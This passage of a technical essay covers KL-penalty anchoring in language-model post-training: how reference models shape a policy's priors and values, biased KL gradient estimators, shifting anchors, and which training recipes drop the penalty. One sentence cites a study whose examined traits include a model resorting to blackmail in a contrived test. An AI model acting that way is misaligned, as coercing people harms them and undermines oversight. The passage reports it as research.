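| Tulu 2 7B (based on Llama 2) | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The choice of reference model affects the result even when the data and the starting point stay the same. With Mistral Instruct as its reference, the Mistral model nearly matched Mistral Instruct's own score of 20.55 at $\beta=1$, a hundred times the value that worked best when the Mistral model was its own reference. This makes sense, since a strong anchor helps when the reference is better than the starting point.

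Llama 3 70B scored 34.40 by itself, but it was a worse reference for the Mistral model than a copy of the Mistral model from before training. In theory, the anchored optimum earns at least as much reward as the reference model, so these runs probably ended far from that optimum. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference model helps only if it is similar to the model being trained. DPO's reliance on only the responses in the dataset and the small network's limits could also be responsible.

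Their experiment measured the quality of responses, not values. Bhatia and colleagues measured values but varied β, and Christian and colleagues changed the reward model's starting point. None of them tested whether swapping the reference model changes a policy's values. Under the log-odds rule, if two policies have the same reward and β but different reference models, the gap between their log-odds for any two stances should equal the gap between the reference models' log-odds. That should hold at every β, provided the reward depends only on the stance. Without this experiment, the case for a hidden prior over values rests on the mathematics and indirect evidence.

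### Does the prior need fixing?

One defense of anchoring is that human text is a sensible prior when rewards are unreliable, because it contains much common sense that a reward model may lack. This is a good reason to have an anchor, but the usual reference model has moved away from human text through supervised fine-tuning, often on text that other models wrote. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on WildChat makes models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A model anchored to the result inherits one company's earlier product decisions as well as the common sense in human text.

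Another defense is that enough reward, or a small enough β, overrides the prior. Liu and colleagues' results show this happening as β shrinks. Before training, their Mistral model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in 43.5% of pairs. After DPO, the figure was 49.5% at $\beta=0.1$, 60.5% at 0.01 and 70.4% at 0.005. But response quality peaked at $\beta=0.01$, and at 0.005 it was well below its level at 0.1.

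A small β also has a drawback on questions of taste. As in the coffee and tea example, it brings policies whose reference models favor opposite answers closer together only by pushing both toward the majority's answer.

The most convincing defense is that every method needs some default. Dropping the reference model from the DPO loss doesn't produce a neutral objective. Liu and colleagues prove that it amounts to maximizing reward plus β times entropy, which treats all token sequences as equally good in advance. They compared this with ordinary DPO, and with a version whose reference is the probability of the response without its prompt:

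| Default | AlpacaEval 2 score | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, given the prompt (DPO) | 16.25 | 359 |
| Fine-tuned model, without the prompt | 13.63 | 389 |
| All token sequences equal | 12.84 | 745 |

The equal default did worst and roughly doubled the length of responses. It also isn't neutral between opinions, because an opinion with 10,000 acceptable wordings starts with 10,000 times the weight of an opinion with one. Xiao and colleagues' conditional method has the same problem, because it applies an equal default to every response whose reference probability is above a threshold. The flaw in KL anchoring is therefore that developers rarely check what the prior favors, not that a prior exists.

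### Choosing, mixing or writing down the default

The most direct remedy is a better reference model. Supervised fine-tuning strongly affects values, so changing its data should change both the anchor and the starting point. However, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) reports that removing examples with an undesirable trait from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it examines include expressing negative emotions, being confused about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Developers who filter the data therefore still have to test the resulting model for the trait.

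Another option is to anchor to several models at once. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) argues that a single reference gives training a narrow perspective and ties the policy to one model's quirks. It derives the exact optimum when the penalty is a weighted average of the KL divergences from several reference models, with weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one:

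$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\prod_i \pi_{\text{ref},i}(y)^{\alpha_i}$$

The combined prior is a geometric mean of the reference models' probabilities, because averaging the penalties averages the log-probabilities. An earlier method replaced the geometric mean with a harmonic one by optimizing a lower bound on the objective. One could also average the probabilities themselves and use the result as a single reference model.

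These averages differ a lot when one model is extreme. Suppose one reference model recommends coffee 99.9% of the time, the other 50%, and both count equally. Averaging the probabilities gives coffee 75%, the geometric mean gives 96.9%, and the harmonic mean gives 99.7%. Under the last two, a response becomes rare if either model almost never gives it. This helps keep out nonsense but represents a range of views poorly.

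The geometric mean also applies to individual wordings, so the combined prior can favor a view that none of the reference models favors. Suppose two reference models each express views V and W half the time. Both use the same sentence for V. For W, one model uses one phrasing 49% of the time and another 1%, and the other model does the reverse. With equal weights, the combined prior gives V 78% of the time, because the geometric mean favors phrasings that are likely under both models. Adding reference models therefore doesn't guarantee balance, and someone still has to choose the weights.

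A developer could instead set the default explicitly for the questions that matter. If $p(m)$ is the desired share of responses with meaning $m$ when rewards are equal, adding

$$\beta\log\frac{p(m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m)}$$

to the reward replaces the reference model's prior over meanings with $p$, while the reference model still governs the wording. If the reference model supports a proposal 90% of the time and opposes it 10%, an even default at $\beta=0.1$ requires a relative bonus of only 0.22 points for opposing it. Estimating $\pi_{\text{ref}}(m)$ takes samples and a way to classify them, such as the stance classifier that Bhatia and colleagues used, which agreed with their own judgments 92% of the time on a small sample.

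This correction doesn't change values inherited through the reward model, and a policy could learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. It also covers only the topics that someone thought to list. For each topic, the developer has to choose a default, such as an even split or the split in public opinion, instead of inheriting it from the starting model.

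## What training runs do with the penalty

The tilted distribution is the optimal policy for the anchored objective, but no training run computes that objective exactly. Training code estimates the KL divergence from samples, some runs replace the reference model partway through, and several recent recipes omit the penalty. Some of these choices change the policy that training moves toward, while others change only how fast training approaches it.

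### Estimating the divergence from samples

The KL divergence is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1000}$ possible responses of 200 tokens, so training code estimates the divergence by averaging the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over the responses it has already sampled. The log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, which can be computed quickly from the two models' outputs.

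Three estimators are common. For a response or token $y$ sampled from the policy, let $w=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. The table applies the estimators to the two-response example from the background section. In that example, the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, the policy assigns 0.5 to each, and the true divergence is 0.51 nats.

| Estimator | Formula | Value if A is sampled | Value if B is sampled | Average |
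|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $-\log w$ | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| k2 | $\tfrac12(\log w)^2$ | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| k3 | $w-1-\log w$ | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence. Its average is correct, but single values vary widely and can be negative. k3 adds $w-1$, which averages zero under the policy, so the estimate stays unbiased. Its values are never negative and usually vary less. k2 is biased, though the bias is small when the two models are close.

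### How an unbiased estimate gives a biased gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, not its value. Changing the policy changes the average of an estimator $k$ in two ways, because it changes which responses the policy samples and also the estimate for each response:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,k\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\,]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k]$$

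Subtracting the estimate from the reward gives only the first term, because reinforcement learning treats a reward as a fixed number attached to a response. Adding the estimate to the loss gives only the second, because automatic differentiation takes the sampled responses as given. PPO implementations traditionally put the penalty in the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, moved it into the loss to keep the calculation of advantages simple. (A response's advantage is its reward relative to the others in its group.)

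Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out what this does. For k1 the second term is the average of $\nabla\log\pi$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise and no penalty. The same algebra gives the penalty that each placement really applies when the response is a single choice:

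| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | KL(π‖π_ref), as intended | none |
| k2 | neither divergence | KL(π‖π_ref), as intended |
| k3 | KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π) | KL(π_ref‖π) |

So k2, the only biased estimator, gives the right gradient when used in the loss, while k3, the standard choice for GRPO, penalizes the KL divergence in the other direction. Tang and Munos call this effect incidental. Multiplying the added $w-1$ by any constant would leave the estimate unbiased but scale the strength of the penalty by the same factor.

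k3 in the reward is worse, because it can push the policy away from the reference model. Suppose the policy has moved to 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. k1 gives A a bonus of $2.2\beta$ and B a penalty of the same size, which pulls the policy back. k3 is large whenever the two models disagree in either direction, so it penalizes A by $5.8\beta$ and B by only $1.3\beta$, and the policy drops A further. The objective in the table has no maximum at all, since $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ grows without limit as A disappears.

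In text, the choice of one token also affects the divergence at later tokens. Suppose the first token determines which of two continuations follows, and the policy has diverged from the reference model only in the second. Choosing the first continuation would reduce the divergence, but a loss that treats each token separately doesn't train the policy to do so. Tang and Munos show that the correct gradient weights each token by the log-ratios of that token and all later ones. Without the later log-ratios, even k2 in the loss gives only part of the gradient.

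Simple changes can fix the error at each token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) keeps the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report for an open-weight model, multiplies k3 by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. When the two policies are the same, this ratio equals 1 and leaves the value of k3 unchanged, but its gradient, $\nabla\log\pi$, supplies the missing term. According to the report, the uncorrected k3 gives unbounded weight to tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference model, which can destabilize training.

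### What the bias does to the trained policy

For a single choice, using k3 in the loss leads the policy to the forward penalty's solution instead of the tilted distribution. In the three-response example at $\beta=1$, this raises C's share from 6% to 47%. Tang and Munos confirmed the difference in simulations with 100 possible responses, where the policy approached the forward penalty's solution and stopped getting closer to the tilted distribution.

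The error matters less when the policy stays close to the reference model, because the two directions of KL divergence are then nearly equal. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math problems with $\beta=0.001$, and the wrong and right gradients gave similar reward at each level of divergence from the reference model. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL divergence between them. The models started far apart, and training with k3 in the loss made little progress.

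Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the placements at larger values of β, between 0.05 and 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 7,500 math problems and evaluated the models on other math problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology.

- With k1 in the loss, several runs became unstable. The stable ones performed about as well as runs without a penalty, as the algebra predicts.
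- With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β.
- With k3 in the loss, training was stable.
- With k1 in the reward, the only unbiased option of the four, training was stable and the models scored highest. For Qwen at $\beta=0.05$, scores were 6% higher on math and 19% higher on the sciences than with k3 in the loss, in relative terms. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%.

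The collapses are convincing evidence that the gradient matters. The two stable options are harder to compare, because the same β gives them different targets and possibly anchors of different strength. A smaller β gave better scores in both, so a weaker effective anchor could explain part of the gap. Comparing the models at equal divergence would help to settle this. Shah and colleagues also found that adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, beat adding k3 to the loss alone. They acknowledge that their measurements of entropy and divergence don't directly explain the difference in performance.

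### Anchors that move

Some methods penalize divergence from both the starting model $\pi_0$ and the latest policy $\pi_t$. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* gives them weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. As with several fixed reference models, the two penalties act like one penalty toward a normalized geometric mean, because their logarithms combine:

$$\begin{aligned}&\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\\&\quad=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y)-\log\big(\pi_0(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha}\big)\big]\\&\quad=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mix}})-\log C\end{aligned}$$

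Here $\pi_{\text{mix}}=\pi_0^{\alpha}\pi_t^{1-\alpha}/C$, where $C$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ sum to one. Since $C$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, it doesn't affect the optimum.

The solution of each round is therefore proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\pi_t^{1-\alpha}e^{r/\beta}$. If every round reaches its solution, the policy is always a tilted version of the starting model:

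$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{c_t\,r(y)/\beta},\qquad c_{t+1}=1+(1-\alpha)\,c_t,\qquad c_0=0$$

For positive $\alpha$, $c_t$ approaches $1/\alpha$, so the policy approaches the tilted distribution for a penalty of $\alpha\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, it converges to the same policy as a single penalty toward the starting model with $\beta=0.01$. The penalty toward the latest policy slows training but doesn't change the policy it converges to.

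The paper argues that the mix lets the policy reach high-reward responses that the starting model hardly supports. The exact solution doesn't support this, because every round's policy is still a reweighted version of the starting model. But the method does work better in practice. In helpfulness tests judged by Qwen2-72B, PPO beat the starting model 80.9% of the time with the usual penalty and 88.4% with both penalties. The weaker pull toward the starting model could explain a higher reward, but not why the method also earned more reward at the same divergence. That result suggests that the second penalty makes optimization work better.

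Resetting the anchor is the case where $\alpha=0$. Each round takes the previous round's policy as its reference model, and the rewards add up in the exponent:

$$\pi_n(y)\propto\pi_{n-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\propto\dots\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{n\,r(y)/\beta}$$

So $n$ converged rounds at β give the same policy as one round at $\beta/n$. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the same equivalence. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, the policy gives C 6% of the time after one round, 26% after two, and 94% after five. With enough resets, any fixed β eventually has the same effect as no penalty, except that responses tied for the highest reward keep their original odds relative to each other.

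Resetting the anchor can also make the logged divergence misleading. In the example, the first round moves the policy 0.12 nats from its anchor, and the second moves it 0.28 nats from the new anchor. After both rounds, the policy is 0.92 nats from the starting model, more than twice the sum of those two values.

The equivalence requires each round to converge to the right target. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that Kimi-style squared-loss methods generally do not. Their loss subtracts a baseline from the reward, and the objective is biased relative to that round's target unless the baseline is exactly right.

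In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a case where moving the anchor was necessary but not enough. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a penalty until its score on the AIME 2024 math competition peaked, then continued from that checkpoint with penalties of different strengths ($\beta$). Anchoring to the original base model made performance deteriorate quickly, so they anchored to the peak checkpoint. With $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.1, the score still fell eventually, but later than without a penalty. With $\beta=1$, it neither fell nor improved.

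They attribute the decline to the usual direction of the KL divergence, which penalizes a policy little for dropping good solutions. Their own experiment casts doubt on this explanation. The main runs used k3 in the loss, whose gradient at each token follows the other direction. Runs with k2, whose gradient follows the usual direction, showed the same pattern. They prevented the decline by removing the penalty and adding one correct response from the reference model to each group of training samples.

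### Which recipes keep the penalty

In the first RLHF work on language models, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target KL divergence and adjusted the penalty coefficient β during training to reach it, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*. Each update raised β by up to 2% if the divergence was too high and lowered it by up to 2% if it was too low. Runs with different random seeds therefore ended at similar divergences. Later practice moved to a small fixed β, and many recipes for training reasoning models then dropped the penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report for an open-weight model, says the penalty was dropped "to accelerate RL improvement".

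| Recipe | Penalty toward a reference model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open Instruct, an open training codebase | β = 0.05, in the loss | Lambert |
| DeepSeek-R1 | β = 0.001 | Huang and colleagues |
| DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO | none | Huang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | strength varies by domain; weak or absent for math | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| GLM-5, reasoning stage | none | *GLM-5* |
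| Kimi K2 to K3 | none, and no reference model | Lambert |
| TMax, for agents that use a computer terminal | none | Lambert |

These coefficients aren't directly comparable. GRPO usually divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which is about 0.5 on a problem the model solves half the time and 0.1 on one it solves 1% of the time. A smaller divisor makes the rewards larger relative to the penalty, so the same coefficient anchors the policy less strongly on very hard problems.

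Checkable rewards weaken the main argument for a penalty because, as Lambert notes, they are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models. However, the runs by Huang and colleagues show that a model can still overfit its training problems even when every answer is graded correctly. Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation, because training no longer has to store the reference model or score responses with it.

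A third argument against the penalty is that it prevents perfect accuracy. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that with pass/fail rewards, a KL penalty in either direction leaves some probability on wrong answers at the optimum. For the usual direction, that probability is negligible at common values of β. If the reference model passes 10% of the time, the optimum at $\beta=0.04$ fails about once in eight billion attempts. For the other direction, which k3 in the loss approximates, the failure rate is about β times the reference model's failure rate, or 3.6%. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation reduces this to about 0.1%. The theorem is therefore a better argument for fixing the estimator or using a small β than for removing the penalty.

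In practice, the strongest reason to drop the penalty is that results are often better without it. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, and the version without a penalty did best. For TMax, which Lambert co-wrote, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it. But removing the penalty lowered test scores in Lee and colleagues' experiments with competition math.

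GLM-5 also brings an anchor back at the end. After its reasoning stage and a later stage of general training, a final stage restores skills lost along the way. It samples responses from the current model and uses as the advantage

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

for each token $y_i$, where the teacher is a checkpoint from an earlier stage. This is the negative of k1 in the reward, so the stage consists of a KL penalty with no reward at all. Each prompt comes from one teacher's training set, so different prompts have different anchors.

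### Staying close to the sampler

As training runs dropped penalties toward a reference model, it became more important to limit drift between the policy that generates responses and the policy being updated. In large runs, one set of machines generates responses while another updates the weights, so the responses may come from a slightly older policy. The two systems can also compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights. Updates then train the current policy on responses it might not give, and errors accumulate over long tasks. Lambert reports that in TMax, instability increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5.

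Several recipes handle mismatch between the training and generating policies by discarding data. GLM-5's training ignores tokens whose probabilities under the training and generating systems differ by more than a factor of two. DeepSeek-V3.2's training ignores responses with below-average reward if the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated them. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) instead used a KL penalty with $\beta=0.04$ toward the policy that generated the data, because its small models were trained from scratch and had no reference model. When rewards were sparse and came only at the end, GRPO collapsed without this penalty.

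A limit on drift from the sampler doesn't anchor the policy to its starting point, because the sampler keeps moving too. As with resets, many small steps can add up to any distance. If rewards are normally distributed and every update tilts the policy by the same amount, the total divergence grows with the square of the number of updates, so a hundred updates of 0.001 nats each can take a policy 10 nats from the starting model. Such a limit can keep training stable, but it can't preserve the reference model's knowledge, values or variety over a long run.

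However, a fixed anchor can help with sampler drift. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a number puzzle with responses from increasingly outdated policies. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a penalty toward the original model with $\beta=0.005$ stabilized it, whether applied as k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. They note that regularly resetting the reference model can also close the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty.

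### Does β = 0 give the plain objective?

In theory, setting $\beta=0$ leaves expected reward as the only objective, which Dymetman warns can lead to forgetting. But when several policies tie for the highest expected reward, the optimizer determines which one training finds.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the starting model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models scored nearly as well as before on unrelated benchmarks, while the scores of the models trained with supervised fine-tuning fell much more.

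A model's divergence from the original model on the new task predicted how much it forgot. In a small image-classification experiment, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ explained 96% of the variation in forgetting and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ explained 93%. For the language models, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ explained 71%.

To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions. GRPO and a simpler method that trains only on the model's own correct answers both stayed close to the original model. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, which train on responses from other sources, moved further from it. So staying close depended on learning from the model's own samples, not on learning from wrong answers.

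Their theorem shows that, with pass/fail rewards and under certain conditions, training without a penalty converges to the policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ among those that always pass. If the network can represent every distribution, that policy is the starting model conditioned on passing, and the optimum of the anchored objective approaches the same policy as β shrinks to zero.

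The theorem models training as repeatedly keeping the correct samples and fitting the policy to them. Sinha and colleagues' formula for the odds of two outcomes implies that ordinary gradient ascent behaves differently. In the earlier example with a common correct answer (30%) and a rare one (2%), conditioning on passing keeps the common answer 15 times as likely as the rare one. If we treat all wrong answers as a single outcome and follow the exact gradient, the common answer is about 200 times as likely by the time the policy is 99% correct.

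Losing rare good answers barely changes the KL divergence. A policy that always gives the common answer is 1.20 nats from the starting model, and the closest policy that always passes is 1.14 nats away. A model can therefore stay close to its starting point, as Shenfeld and colleagues found, and still lose those answers.

A policy can retain old behavior without training on its own samples. In the image experiment, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training on its own samples also doesn't always prevent forgetting, as Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show in a model with one old behavior and one new one. Such training keeps the old behavior if the target distribution includes it, but TTT-Discover, a method whose objective favors the highest rewards, can still abandon the old behavior if its KL anchor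 is too weak. Shenfeld and colleagues say their result remains untested at the scale of frontier models.

### A changed target or a short path?

A trained policy may be close to its reference model because the penalty puts the optimum there, or because training stopped before the policy had gone far. With longer training, the policy will stay where it is if the penalty is responsible, but will keep moving if training stopped early. In the second case, changing the learning rate will also change the result.

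Varying the starting weights is another way to test whether training reaches the anchored optimum. Two runs with the same reward, reference model and β but different starting weights should end at the same policy if both reach it. If training stops before then, each policy should still resemble its own starting point.

One can also check whether the penalty is limiting a single run. At the anchored optimum, one more nat of divergence adds exactly $\beta$ to the expected reward. With $\beta=0.001$, a run whose reward is still rising by 0.05 per nat when it stops is gaining fifty times what the penalty takes away. Any closeness that policy has to the reference model comes from the optimizer and the decision to stop, not from the penalty.
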